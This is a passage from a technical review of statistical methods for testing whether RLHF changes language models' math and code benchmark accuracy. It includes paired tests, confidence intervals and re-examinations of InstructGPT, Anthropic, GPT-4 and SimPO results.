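Even with the right checkpoints and a sound protocol, a comparison can mislead by chance. HumanEval has 164 problems, so a five-point loss is only about eight of them, and a different set of 164 equally hard problems might show no loss. A statistical test estimates how likely a difference that large would be by chance alone. It can't detect a faulty extractor or template, so a tester also has to read the model's replies.

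### The error on one score

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from a much larger pool of similar questions. If a model gets a share p of n questions right, the standard error of its score is

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

The standard error is roughly how much the score tends to differ from the accuracy the model would have on the whole pool of questions. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the score.

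| Test | Questions | Accuracy | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 50% | 9.1 points | ±17.9 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 50% | 3.9 points | ±7.7 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 60% | 2.2 points | ±4.3 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 70% | 1.3 points | ±2.5 |

The formula assumes that the questions are independent. MGSM, a multilingual math test, has 250 problems, each in ten languages, and a model that fails a problem in one language will often fail it in another. When Miller accounted for this correlation with Anthropic's models, the standard error rose from 0.86 points to 1.62. For the same reason, ten replies to each of 100 questions don't count as 1,000 independent questions.

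The interval also relies on the normal distribution, which is a poor approximation for small tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests in which they knew the true accuracy. With 100 questions, the 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. If a model solves all 30 AIME questions, the standard error is zero, so the interval has no width. The Wilson interval, one of the replacements that Bowyer and colleagues recommend, would run from about 89% to 100%. On a test as large as GSM8K, the choice of interval hardly matters.

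### Pairing the two checkpoints

If two models each scored 50% on different sets of 164 problems, the standard error of the difference would be √(3.9² + 3.9²), or about 5.5 points. But the checkpoints before and after RLHF answer the same problems, and a problem that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. A paired test compares them problem by problem, so this shared difficulty cancels out.

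Suppose the two checkpoints get these invented results on HumanEval:

| | Right after RLHF | Wrong after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Right before RLHF | 86 | 14 |
| Wrong before RLHF | 6 | 58 |

The model lost 14 problems and gained 6, so its score fell from 61.0% to 56.1%, a change of −4.9 points. The paired standard error depends on the lost and gained problems:

standard error = √(lost + gained − (lost − gained)² / n) / n = √(20 − 64/164) / 164 ≈ 2.7 points

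That is half the 5.4 points that an unpaired calculation would give. The 95% interval runs from −10.2 to +0.4 points.

McNemar's test calculates how likely a split at least this uneven between losses and gains would be if RLHF had no effect on accuracy. In that case, each of the 20 changed problems would be equally likely to be a loss or a gain, and the chance of 14 or more losses would be 5.8%. Counting equally uneven splits in the other direction doubles this, so the p-value is about 0.12. By the usual 0.05 standard, chance remains a reasonable explanation. The result is close to that threshold, though, since 15 losses and 5 gains would have given a p-value of 0.04.

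The same net loss of eight problems can be strong or weak evidence, depending on how many problems changed:

| Lost | Gained | Change | Standard error | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | −4.9 points | 1.7 points | 0.008 |
| 14 | 6 | −4.9 points | 2.7 points | 0.12 |
| 40 | 32 | −4.9 points | 5.2 points | 0.41 |

A paper that gives only the two scores doesn't let a reader tell these cases apart.

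*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki et al., 2026) uses McNemar's test to check whether compression has damaged a model. The test is one-sided, meaning it looks only for a loss in accuracy, which halves the p-value. That makes sense for compression, which nobody expects to improve a model, but RLHF could plausibly raise or lower accuracy.

They also measured how many answers are marked differently when the model is unchanged. Running the same Llama model twice on about 25,000 questions changed 1.3% of the marks, and moving it to other hardware or software changed up to 2.8%. For compressed versions, the number of changed marks was a poor indicator of lost accuracy. One version changed 8.7% of the marks without losing accuracy, while another changed 9.0% and lost 0.8 points (p ≈ 0.00002). A large test can therefore detect a very small drop in accuracy, as long as clearly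 more answers go from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

A software fault can also produce a tiny p-value. In the same study, a compressed 70-billion-parameter model's score fell from 57.2% to 17.7%, too large a drop to be chance. The drop was much less severe when Kübler and colleagues spot-checked the model in a different program, and they suspect a bug in the first one. They had to leave out the 70B models' math test because a parsing mismatch had pushed even the uncompressed model's score close to zero.

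### How small a change a test can detect

Before running a test, it's worth checking whether it could detect the expected effect. Miller gives a formula for the number of questions needed. For one reply per question, it is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × share of questions that change / (difference)²

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 0.05, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the chosen size. If results change on 12% of the questions, as in the HumanEval example, the smallest difference the test can detect with that probability is 7.6 points on HumanEval, 4.3 on MATH-500 and 2.7 on GSM8K. A real three-point loss on HumanEval would usually go undetected.

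Taking several replies to each question helps, because part of the error comes from sampling. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates this from the error due to which questions happen to be in the test:

total variance = variance between questions + variance between replies to the same question

For models with about 50% accuracy on HumanEval, Wang estimates that a difference must reach 11 points to be significant in an unpaired test and 8 points in a paired one. Pairing the models and averaging many replies lowers this to between 2 and 4 points. McNemar's test no longer applies to averages, but the tester can subtract the two average scores on each question and use the variance of those differences:

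standard error = √(variance of the differences / n)

Repeating a run many times removes only the error that comes from sampling the model's answers. Every run uses the same questions, so the spread between seeds can't substitute for the standard error. Miller also advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce the variation, since that measures the model under different conditions.

Averaging needs care with RLHF because preference training can make a model's replies more predictable. Wang compares a hypothetical model that is right 60% of the time on every question with one that is right 90% of the time. The 30-point gap matters to someone who asks each question once, but if each model answered many times and submitted its most common answer, both would score 100%.

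### Questions lost and gained

In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026) applied this item-by-item comparison to nearly 30 pairs of models. They call a change from a right answer to a wrong one "forgetting" and the reverse "backward transfer". The change in accuracy is the share of items with backward transfer minus the share with forgetting, so equally large gains can hide large losses.

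On multiple-choice tests, some of these changes come from guessing. Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows the answer or picks one of the k options at random. For every lucky guess there should then be k − 1 wrong ones, so the share of lucky guesses is the share of wrong answers divided by k − 1. A question that the model guessed correctly before training can turn into an error afterward without any loss of knowledge:

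expected forgetting by chance = (1 − accuracy before) / (k − 1) × (1 − accuracy after)

They subtract this from the observed share and set any negative result to zero. If accuracy falls from 80% to 70% on a test with four options, the correction is 0.20 / 3 × 0.30, or 2 points. Observed forgetting of 10% would become 8%. (The paper gives "about 6%" for this example, which doesn't follow from its formula.)

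GSM8K, MATH and HumanEval don't need this correction, because a random guess is almost never right, but sampling creates a similar problem. If a model solves a problem half the time, two runs of the same weights will show a change from right to wrong a quarter of the time. To check their multiple-choice results, Harmon and colleagues counted a change only when two runs before training agreed with each other and two runs after training did too, and the overall pattern held. The same check would suit math and code.

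The next table gives some of their results on six sets of math problems with open answers, including MATH-500 and AIME. All figures are shares of the questions.

| Starting model and training | Right before | Lost | Gained | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, instruction tuning | 8.4% | 2.5% | 14.9% | 20.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, instruction tuning | 18.7% | 3.9% | 18.6% | 33.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, further pretraining on code | 8.4% | 4.6% | 4.0% | 7.8% |
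| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, reasoning training on code | 28.9% | 11.4% | 15.8% | 33.4% |

Pretraining the 3B model on code lowered its average by only 0.6 points, yet it lost more than half of the questions it had previously answered correctly. Reasoning training on code raised the 7B model's average by 4.5 points, but it still lost 11.4% of the questions. Some of these losses must be due to sampling luck, since the models answered at a temperature of 0.6 and many of the problems were hard for them.

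Harmon and colleagues argue that such losses matter because one piece of knowledge can't replace another. Remembering one US president, for example, doesn't make up for forgetting a different one. This argument is more convincing for facts than for arithmetic. If a model loses one GSM8K problem and gains another that needs the same steps, its ability is probably unchanged. But if the losses are mostly in geometry and the gains mostly in algebra, the average hides a real change, so it's worth sorting lost and gained questions by subject.

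The study's findings about code concern what happens to other abilities when a model trains on code, not whether models can write programs. Part of the apparent forgetting came from the format of the answers. Some models trained on code put the answer inside a Python program, or gave a number when the answer should have been a letter. Using a language model to extract the answers corrected some outliers but didn't change the general trends. The apparent forgetting also depended on the prompt. Code-pretrained models seemed to forget a great deal when Harmon and colleagues tested base models in a chat template without examples, and much less with solved examples.

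The study also does not isolate the effect of RLHF, because its instruction-tuning results compare base models with finished instruct models. The instruct models showed large gains in mathematics and low to moderate forgetting overall.

### An audit from start to finish

Suppose a team tests an SFT model and the RLHF model trained from it on MATH-500, with one reply per problem, and finds that accuracy fell from 62.0% to 55.0%. These results are invented, but a real comparison could follow the same steps in the same order.

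The team first stores every reply from both checkpoints, including wrong and unfinished ones, with the exact prompt and the reason generation stopped. Without these records, the team would have to generate new replies to check anything, and sampling would make them differ from the originals.

It then scores the stored replies again with a second extractor that uses different rules:

| Protocol | Before RLHF | After RLHF | Lost | Gained | Change (95% interval) |
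|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original extractor | 62.0% | 55.0% | 60 | 25 | −7.0 (−10.6 to −3.4) |
| Second extractor | 62.8% | 60.8% | 42 | 32 | −2.0 (−5.4 to +1.4) |

The second extractor might be accepting wrong answers, so the next step is to read replies by hand. With only 60 lost problems, the team can read them all; with several hundred, it would take a random sample. The readers compare the two replies to each problem without knowing which checkpoint wrote which, and sort the failures:

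| Why the later reply scored zero | Problems |
|---|---|
| Wrong reasoning | 33 |
| Right answer that the extractor didn't read | 20 |
| Cut off at the token limit | 4 |
| Right answer that the grader rejected | 2 |
| Refusal to answer | 1 |

About a third of the problems counted as lost were not actually lost. A refusal fails the user, but it isn't a mathematical error. The problems with wrong reasoning may be real losses, although the earlier model may have solved some of them by luck.

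The team should read the gained problems in the same way, so that it doesn't correct errors in only one model's favor. It also needs to sample problems that were scored as wrong for both checkpoints. In this example, the second extractor found nine right answers from the RLHF model and two from the SFT model among those problems.

Next, the team changes one setting at a time and scores both checkpoints after each change. If it changed the template and the temperature together, it couldn't tell which one had changed the gap. It makes sense to start with settings that can be tested on the stored replies, such as the grader or a lower token limit, and then generate new replies to test the template, the solved examples and the temperature. Separate tests can still miss faults that hide each other, such as a bad extractor and a low token limit, so the team should finish with one run that includes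 all the repairs.

Say that only the extractor makes a clear difference. The last step is to estimate the interaction, the amount by which changing the extractor changes the effect of RLHF:

interaction = −7.0 − (−2.0) = −5.0 points

Its standard error also has to come from the individual questions. The second extractor recovered 29 right answers from the RLHF model and 4 from the SFT model, and in this example no problem appears in both groups. Each of the 29 counts as −1 and each of the 4 as +1:

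standard error = √(33 − 25²/500) / 500 ≈ 1.1 points

The 95% interval for the interaction is −7.2 to −2.8 points. It is narrower than the interval for either change in accuracy because both extractors read the same replies. Resampling the questions with replacement many times and recalculating the interaction each time also gives an interval. Lyu resampled questions this way for the intervals on the format share.

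The interaction directly tests whether the loss differs between the two extractors. Finding a significant loss with one extractor but not the other would not have been enough to show a difference, because two results can fall on opposite sides of the 0.05 threshold even when the difference between them is tiny.

The extractor caused about five of the seven points. The other two could be a real loss or chance, and the interval still allows a loss of more than five points, so the team can't report that RLHF did no harm to the model's math accuracy. At the rate of change seen with the second extractor, the team would need about 2,900 problems to have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point loss. The full MATH test set has 5,000, which is enough.

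This verdict applies to one training run, and another run with the same data might turn out differently.

### Choosing a protocol after seeing the scores

An audit produces many results, so a tester can pick the one they prefer. If RLHF had no effect and someone ran 20 independent tests, there would be a 64% chance of at least one p-value below 0.05. Protocols that use the same questions aren't independent, so the real figure is lower, but it is still well above 5%. The gaps between extractors in Lyu's study show how much a tester could change the result by choosing an extractor.

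Researchers' expectations can bias the comparison in either direction. Someone who expects an alignment tax might report results from the protocol that shows the largest loss, while someone who expects none might keep fixing the evaluation harness only until the loss disappears. Neither has to be dishonest, because each fix may be reasonable in itself.

The best protection is to use practice questions to choose the main protocol and the planned checks before looking at any test scores. If the audit uncovers a fault, the tester should fix it for both checkpoints and publish the results from before and after the fix. The tester should not choose a protocol because it scores highest on the test questions.

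When a report includes many comparisons, its p-values should be corrected for the number of tests. *XREPOTEST* (2026), a benchmark in which models write unit tests, ran McNemar's test on 90 pairs of models and applied the Holm–Bonferroni correction. This correction compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on. After the correction, 56 of the 90 differences were still significant.

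Kübler and colleagues offer a method for researchers who test several benchmarks and highlight the worst drop. Each simulation takes the questions on each benchmark whose answers changed between right and wrong, randomly labels each change a loss or a gain with equal probability, and records the largest drop relative to its standard error. The p-value is the share of simulations in which that value is at least as large as the one actually observed.

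### What to disclose

The blog post *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* criticizes developers for almost always using standard errors when they show error bars at all. A bar of one standard error is about half as long as a 95% interval, so readers need to know which one is shown. Miller recommends reporting the number of questions, the paired difference with its standard error, and the correlation between the two models' scores. Wang asks benchmark maintainers to release results for every question, preferably with several replies to each.

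For a claim that RLHF changed accuracy in math or code, a report should disclose at least:

- the exact checkpoints and all the training that took place between them
- the benchmark version and the number of questions
- one complete prompt for each checkpoint, including the template, system message and solved examples
- the temperature, token limit, stop strings, number of replies per question, software version and hardware
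- the code of the extractor and grader, with the extraction rate and the share of unfinished replies for each checkpoint
- both scores, the numbers of questions lost and gained, and the difference with its paired 95% interval
- every protocol the team tried, and which one it had chosen in advance
- the result for every question and, where the license allows, the replies themselves

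## Early laboratory reports re-examined

Opinion about how RLHF affects a model's abilities formed around a few papers from 2022 and 2023, none of which disclosed everything on that list. Later authors often cite them together. *RLHF Workflow* (2024), for example, treats it as known that RLHF can harm reasoning, calibration (how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy) and truthfulness. It cites Ouyang and colleagues, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) and OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). These citations don't support the claim for mathematics and code. The first paper has no benchmark for either, the second reports that its largest models got better at programming, and the third reports almost no change on exams.

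### InstructGPT

The InstructGPT paper by Ouyang and colleagues is the usual source for the idea that RLHF carries an alignment tax. After RLHF, scores fell on SQuAD and DROP (reading comprehension), HellaSwag (sentence completion) and French-to-English translation. DROP is the closest of these to mathematics, because some of its questions require counting or simple arithmetic. In the paper's sample question, a passage gives the percentage of a city's population in each age group, and the model has to name the second largest group.

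The "before" model was GPT-3, so the losses include the effects of SFT. The paper also gives scores for an SFT model, which the team trained for 16 passes over the example answers. RLHF started from a different model, which had only two passes, with some of GPT-3's original training text mixed in. Comparing the SFT scores with the RLHF scores therefore doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF either.

The team tested every model at temperature 0, with and without solved examples, and cut each reply at the first line break. SQuAD and DROP use F1, which gives partial credit for words shared with the reference answer. If the reference is "25 to 44", a model that writes only those words scores 100. A model that writes "The second largest group was people aged 25 to 44" scores 50, because only three of its nine words match (the scorer ignores "the"). A model that starts its reply with a line break scores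 zero. Chat training could easily cause either of the last two results without affecting the model's reading comprehension.

Solved examples show the model that answers should be short, which helps separate format from ability. The next table shows the change from GPT-3 for the largest models (175 billion parameters). "Mixed" is the version that Ouyang and colleagues released as InstructGPT. It continued to train on ordinary text during RLHF.

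| Test | RLHF, no examples | RLHF, with examples | Mixed, no examples | Mixed, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | −20.6 | −17.8 | −4.5 | +0.2 |
| DROP | −14.5 | −7.5 | −12.3 | −1.9 |
| French to English | −14.8 | −13.4 | −4.6 | −3.2 |
| HellaSwag | −3.8 | −3.2 | +2.6 | +2.9 |

On DROP, the mixed version trails GPT-3 by 12.3 points without examples and by 1.9 with four. The SFT model trails by 11.7 points without examples and leads by 0.6 with four. Four examples are unlikely to restore a lost ability to read or calculate, so the form of the answers probably caused most of both models' deficits without examples.

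Format doesn't explain all of the losses. Without the mixing, the RLHF model was still 17.8 points behind on SQuAD when it had examples to follow. It also lost three to four points on HellaSwag, where the team compared the probabilities of four possible endings and the model wrote no reply. That loss is too large to be chance, since the test has about 10,000 questions. But the SFT model lost 2.8 points on HellaSwag without examples and 5.0 with them, so RLHF may not have caused the loss.

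Mixing ordinary text into training removed much of the damage, but a penalty for drifting away from GPT-3 did not, even at 100 times its usual strength in tests on the smallest model. This suggests that the ordinary text itself mattered, though it could have preserved either the model's reading ability or its habit of giving short answers.

The paper's evidence on code is anecdotal. In one example, the models had to explain what a list does in a short program. InstructGPT gave a sensible answer that wasn't quite correct, while GPT-3 wrote a set of multiple-choice options. The team picked the prompt to illustrate the behavior and didn't measure how often it occurred. The paper is good evidence that this recipe, without mixing, lowered scores in reading and translation, but it provides very little evidence about mathematics or programming.

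### Anthropic's code models

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic tested programming directly. They asked whether alignment training compromises a model's abilities, and for large models their answer was "an almost-categorical no."

Anthropic started from language models of several sizes, up to 52 billion parameters, that it had fine-tuned on Python code from GitHub, and gave them ordinary chat RLHF. Crowdworkers supplied the preferences by talking with a model and choosing the better of two replies at each step. Nobody had asked them to test coding, and most probably knew little about it, so the data contained hardly any code. The preference model may have seen a little more, because it was first trained on comparisons from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia.

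It is right to compare each code model with the same model after RLHF. But these code models had no SFT on chat replies, so RLHF was also the first training that taught them to respond to requests. In the usual recipe, SFT would account for some of the resulting gain.

On HumanEval, RLHF lowered pass@1 for the smaller models and raised it for the larger ones. The 52B model did better after RLHF at every k tested, from 1 to 100. Bai and colleagues plot these results as curves and describe the improvements as modest.

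### The best of ten settings

RLHF makes a model's output less random, and Bai and colleagues were concerned that the result would depend heavily on the sampling settings. For the 52B models, they tried temperatures of 0, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, each with top_p at 0.95 and at 1. For each k, they reported each model's highest score among the ten combinations, so a single shared temperature can't explain the RLHF model's lead.

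As in a search for the best prompt, taking the highest of ten scores inflates the result, though probably only slightly for pass@1. Estimating pass@100 takes at least 100 sampled replies per problem. If the same replies were used for pass@1, the sampling error at each setting would be at most

√(0.25 / (164 × 100)) ≈ 0.4 points

The best of ten equally good settings would then exceed the true score by about 0.6 points on average. Much of this excess would cancel out because both models had the same search. Luck could matter more for pass@100, where 100 replies amount to only one trial per problem.

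The range of temperatures may even have put the RLHF model at a disadvantage for large k, because a less random model needs a higher temperature to produce varied attempts. If its best temperature was above 1.0, the scan missed its best score. Its lead at k = 100 is notable for this reason, and because base models often catch up with RLVR models when both get many attempts.

The small number of problems is a bigger concern. Wang estimates that even a careful paired test on HumanEval can't confirm a difference smaller than two to four points, and a modest gain may be smaller than that.

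### A prompt that worked slightly better

Bai and colleagues also gave the 52B code model, without further training, a long prompt they call the HHH prompt, for "helpful, honest and harmless". It describes a polite, knowledgeable assistant and includes several short conversations, with a couple of coding examples. At the end, a person asks for help with a Python function. The prompt also supplies the start of the reply, in which the assistant says it has tested the function and knows it is correct, then gives the function's first lines. The model only has to write the rest, so it can't put a chatty introduction before the code.

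With this prompt, the untrained code model did slightly better than the RLHF model did without it. (An appendix describes the prompt's advantage more strongly, as a more significant improvement than RLHF's at many values of k.) The plots have no curve for the RLHF model with the same prompt, so one of the four results needed for a full comparison is missing:

| | HumanEval prompt only | With the HHH prompt |
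|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | Lowest of the three | Slightly above the RLHF model |
| After RLHF | Modestly higher | Not reported |

If the HHH prompt helped the RLHF model as much as it helped the original, RLHF added something the prompt couldn't. If it didn't help the RLHF model at all, RLHF had probably taught the model to do by default what the prompt gets it to do. The three known results are consistent with both possibilities.

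The paper's other tests favor the second explanation. On a group of general knowledge and language benchmarks, RLHF raised the large models' average score when the prompt included no examples, but left it about the same when the prompt included them. This is the expected result if RLHF mainly helped the models understand what the test required.

The RLHF versions of the code models gave popular Stack Overflow answers a larger advantage in probability over unpopular ones than the original models did. This could reflect a deeper change, but making a model less random also tends to widen such gaps. Bai and colleagues make this point when explaining why RLHF increased their measure of gender bias.

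### When the prompt contains bugs

The lead also disappeared when Bai and colleagues put buggy code in the prompt, which usually makes models write worse code. Chen and colleagues found this effect after writing subtly wrong solutions to 30 HumanEval problems and placing three of these, or three correct solutions, before each new problem. Some of their prompts also included an instruction to write correct code even if the earlier code had bugs.

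An assistant that understood what the user wanted would ignore the bugs in the example and write a working function. The RLHF models were not noticeably better at this than the models they started from, even after a scan of temperatures and top_p values.

It's less clear that the bugs removed the lead. A prompt with buggy solutions still contains examples, and examples alone may have been enough for the original model to catch up, as they were on the general benchmarks. Testing both models with correct solutions in the prompt would separate the two explanations, but the paper doesn't report such a test. With only 164 problems, the evaluation could also have missed a small remaining lead.

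### Why did the small models get worse?

The losses in small models are the only direct evidence in these papers that RLHF lowered a programming score. Small models may have less room to learn a new style without losing something else. Bai and colleagues mention earlier research in which larger models forgot less during fine-tuning. They also point out that the human feedback came from conversations with 52B models, so it may have suited models of that size best.

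Forgetting may not be the whole explanation. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* reports that when Anthropic gave the HHH prompt to its code models without any RLHF, the smaller models did significantly worse, while the 13B and 52B models did noticeably better. A prompt doesn't change a model's weights, so the small models can't have forgotten anything. The similar pattern after RLHF could mean that small models handle the role of an assistant badly, whether it comes from a prompt or from training.

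The small models also had weaker controls. The scan of sampling settings covered only the 52B models, so an unsuitable temperature could explain part of the smaller models' losses. The 3B model is missing because its RLHF training was unstable. Training replies were limited to 128 tokens, which might have encouraged programs that were too short. Counting syntax errors and unfinished functions before and after RLHF would help show what went wrong.

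This experiment is good evidence that chat RLHF need not seriously harm a large model's programming, even when the preference data contains almost no code. It is much weaker evidence that RLHF improves programming, since a good prompt achieved at least as much.

### GPT-4 on exams

OpenAI compared GPT-4 before and after RLHF on the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams. The base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF model 74.0%, and OpenAI concluded that post-training had not substantially changed the base model's capability. These averages count every exam equally, so a 25-question math competition has as much weight as a 1,080-question medical exam.

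Six of the exams test mathematics or statistics. Multiplying each percentage by the number of questions gives the number of right answers. (The AMC exams are high school math competitions.)

| Exam | Questions | Right before RLHF | Right after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT Math | 58 | 53 | 50 |
| GRE Quantitative | 40 | 23 | 27 |
| AP Calculus BC | 45 | 30 | 26 |
| AP Statistics | 40 | 24 | 25 |
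| AMC 10 | 25 | 7 | 6 |
| AMC 12 | 25 | 5 | 8 |
| Total | 233 | 142 | 142 |

Both models got 142 questions right overall, or 60.9%. The score fell nine points on calculus and rose 12 points on the AMC 12, but these are changes of four questions and three.

The exact tie overstates how precise the comparison is. The totals for each exam imply that at least eight questions went from right to wrong and at least eight from wrong to right. By the paired formula given earlier, the 95% interval is therefore at least ±3.4 points:

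1.96 × √16 / 233 ≈ 3.4 points

The interval would be wider if more answers changed, which is likely because OpenAI sampled one explanation per question at a temperature of 0.3. A real loss of three or four points in mathematics could easily go unnoticed.

The protocol avoids several of the confounds described so far. OpenAI's sample prompt gives five solved questions, each followed by an explanation and a letter. This format suits a base model and gets both models to reason before answering. The software scores only the letter, so boxes and number formats don't affect the result. The plain-text format may suit the base model somewhat better, which would make the test more likely to show a loss from RLHF than to miss one.

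On some exams, including SAT Math and the GRE, OpenAI prompted the RLHF model for its answer letter in a separate step, while on others it took the letter from the model's explanation. OpenAI noticed this inconsistency only afterward and believed it had little effect. It also found and fixed a bug that had limited the length of replies on the AMC exams. Even with the fix, both models scored close to chance on the 50 five-option AMC questions, so those results provide little evidence about a change in ability.

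Some questions also depended on images that the models probably couldn't see. The RLHF scores in this comparison match GPT-4's text-only scores on the GRE and AMC exams, and in text-only runs a meaningless file name replaced each image. With the images, GPT-4 got 33 of the 40 GRE questions right instead of 27. Questions that neither model can properly answer make a real difference between the models harder to detect. They could also lower the score of a model that admits it can't see the graph more than the score of one that guesses. OpenAI says that complaining about a missing graph was a common failure on AP Statistics.

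OpenAI left written answers out of its comparison of the base and RLHF models because its way of collecting them probably favored a model that follows instructions. This was a sensible precaution, but it means the comparison includes no full solutions or programs. The report's other scores don't provide a before-and-after comparison, because its 92.0% on GSM8K and 67.0% on HumanEval belong to the base model, while its LeetCode results belong to the RLHF model. The later dispute over code fences concerned two released versions of GPT-4, so it doesn't provide one either.

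OpenAI published almost nothing about the training between the two GPT-4 checkpoints, so the comparison may cover SFT as well as RLHF. The comparison is fair evidence that post-training caused no large change in accuracy on multiple-choice mathematics, but it provides no evidence about code.

### The right checkpoints, but no math or code

*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* measured losses relative to an SFT model, which the team made by fine-tuning OpenLLaMA-3B, a small open model, on chat conversations. In the main experiments, the team generated several replies to each prompt with the model, used a reward model to select the best one, and trained the model on the selected replies, repeating this cycle many times. They also checked some findings with PPO and DPO.

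As the reward rose, scores on reading comprehension and translation kept falling, while scores on common-sense questions rose at first and then fell. These declines are better evidence than InstructGPT's that the preference stage itself can lower benchmark scores, because they began after SFT had finished.

None of the seven benchmarks tests code, and only DROP involves much arithmetic. The reading score combines DROP with SQuAD and again uses F1. The translation score, BLEU, counts phrases shared with a reference translation. Both scores can fall when a model adds words to a correct answer. The team recovered some of the losses by averaging the model's weights from before and after RLHF, but averaging could restore short answers as well as lost ability.

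### The four papers together

These papers show that RLHF can lower scores on some language tests, and that mixing in ordinary text or averaging weights can recover part of the loss. They don't establish that RLHF lowers mathematics or programming scores in large models. The only direct comparison on code at that scale found a small gain, and the only one on mathematics found no change, though that result is also consistent with a loss of several points. None of the four papers tested a model on GSM8K or MATH both before and after RLHF.

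The alignment tax has become a ready explanation for low code scores. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) lists Gemma 2 27B Instruct at 51.8% on HumanEval and attributes this "underperformance" to a likely alignment tax. The models ahead of it include Llama 3.3 70B at 88.4% and Qwen2-72B Instruct at 86.0%. Both are more than twice Gemma's size and come from other developers, and the survey describes both as RLHF models too.

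The survey puts part of the blame on the RLHF penalty that keeps a model close to its starting point, but that penalty could more easily limit an improvement than cause a loss. The survey gives no HumanEval score for Gemma from before its preference training, so readers cannot tell whether RLHF lowered the score.

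## GSM8K drops after preference training

Much of the open evidence that preference training harms mathematics comes from *SimPO*, which gives GSM8K scores for nine training methods on four starting models. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open chat model from Meta, fell from 68.69% to 49.81% after DPO. Unlike the early laboratory reports, *SimPO* used a standard math benchmark to score models just before and just after preference training. The team also released its models, and another group got a very different result when it scored one of them under a different protocol.

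### Nine methods and four models

The team made two of the starting models by running SFT on the base versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, then trained them on UltraFeedback, a public set of preference pairs. The other two, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, are finished chat models. Each generated five replies to every UltraFeedback prompt, and a small reward model called PairRM scored them. The team then trained each model to prefer its highest-scoring reply to its lowest-scoring one.

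All nine methods are relatives of DPO that learn from a fixed set of replies. None is PPO, which Ouyang and colleagues used. Four of them include a supervised loss, a term that also trains the model to imitate the preferred reply, as SFT would. These are the GSM8K scores, as percentages:

| Method | Supervised loss | Mistral-Base | Mistral-Instruct | Llama-3-Base | Llama-3-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
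| Before preference training | | 28.13 | 40.49 | 46.32 | 68.69 |
| DPO | no | 21.76 | 40.33 | 38.67 | 49.81 |
| R-DPO | no | 18.12 | 37.00 | 39.27 | 43.90 |
| SimPO | no | 22.21 | 35.25 | 31.54 | 50.72 |
| IPO | no | 27.14 | 39.42 | 22.67 | 58.23 |
| KTO | no | 38.51 | 38.82 | 38.97 | 57.01 |
| CPO | yes | 33.06 | 38.74 | 46.93 | 67.40 |
| SLiC-HF | yes | 33.74 | 39.65 | 48.82 | 66.57 |
| ORPO | yes | 42.15 | 36.85 | 50.04 | 64.59 |
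| RRHF | yes | 4.78 | 37.76 | 44.28 | 66.11 |

The GSM8K score fell in 29 of the 36 comparisons. The largest drops are mostly in the two Llama columns, and Mistral-Instruct never lost more than about five points.

Sampling noise can't explain the 18.9-point fall after DPO, which is 249 of the 1,319 questions. A paired test needs the result for every question, but the two totals limit how large its standard error could be. It would be largest if the model had lost 662 questions and gained 413, the most that the totals allow:

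√(1,075 − 249²/1,319) / 1,319 ≈ 2.4 points

Even then, the fall is nearly eight standard errors. An unlucky training run is also unlikely to explain it. Lu and colleagues trained Llama-3-Instruct three times with a variant of DPO called SamPO, changing only the random seed, and the GSM8K scores ranged from 77.6% to 78.0%.

The team labels the "before" model in the last column "SFT", but says it is unclear how much of the RLHF process Meta's model had already gone through. Lu and colleagues describe Meta's training as including SFT, RLHF and DPO. The column therefore probably shows the effect of a second round of preference training, with somebody else's data, on a model Meta had already tuned.

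The same Llama model's scores hardly changed on most of the other five tests in the set. After DPO, its MMLU score fell from 67.06% to 66.88%, and its sentence completion score rose two points. These five tests are multiple choice, and the usual software scores them by comparing the probabilities of the options. GSM8K is the only test for which the model writes out a reply, so it is the only one where a new writing style could directly lower the score. It is also the only one that needs several steps of arithmetic, so a real loss of ability could also explain the contrast.

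### What the leaderboard test may have penalized

The team followed the protocol of Hugging Face's public leaderboard, with five solved examples before each question. In its paper, the team suggests three possible causes for the drops: the training data, the training settings, and a mismatch between the chat template and the test prompts.

The leaderboard kept an old design of the evaluation harness, which probably sent prompts as plain text. If so, the template mismatch would affect both checkpoints, because Meta had also trained the "before" model with a template. The mismatch could explain the drop only if preference training made the model more dependent on its template. That is possible, but the paper doesn't test it.

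The stop rule may also have contributed to the drop. As described earlier, the leaderboard's software could cut a reply off at a colon. A base-style solution that follows the examples may contain no colon before the answer, but a chat-style solution often starts with something like "Let's break it down:", and the software would stop there and find no answer. If preference training made such openings more common, it would lower the score even if the model's arithmetic stayed the same. The published scores don't show how often this happened, and the team may have used a version without the fault.

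### The same weights under another protocol

Lu and colleagues tested the SimPO team's released Llama model themselves, using lm-evaluation-harness with eight solved examples and strict answer extraction. Their description of the model's training data and its win rate on a chat benchmark show that it is the first release (v0.1), the model in the table above.

| Protocol | Before | After SimPO v0.1 | Change |
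|---|---|---|---|
| Leaderboard, five examples | 68.69% | 50.72% | −17.97 |
| Lu and colleagues, eight examples | 75.06% | 72.93% | −2.13 |

The second protocol raised the original model's score by about 6 points and the SimPO model's by about 22, so 15.8 points of the reported loss, or 88%, depend on which protocol the tester used.

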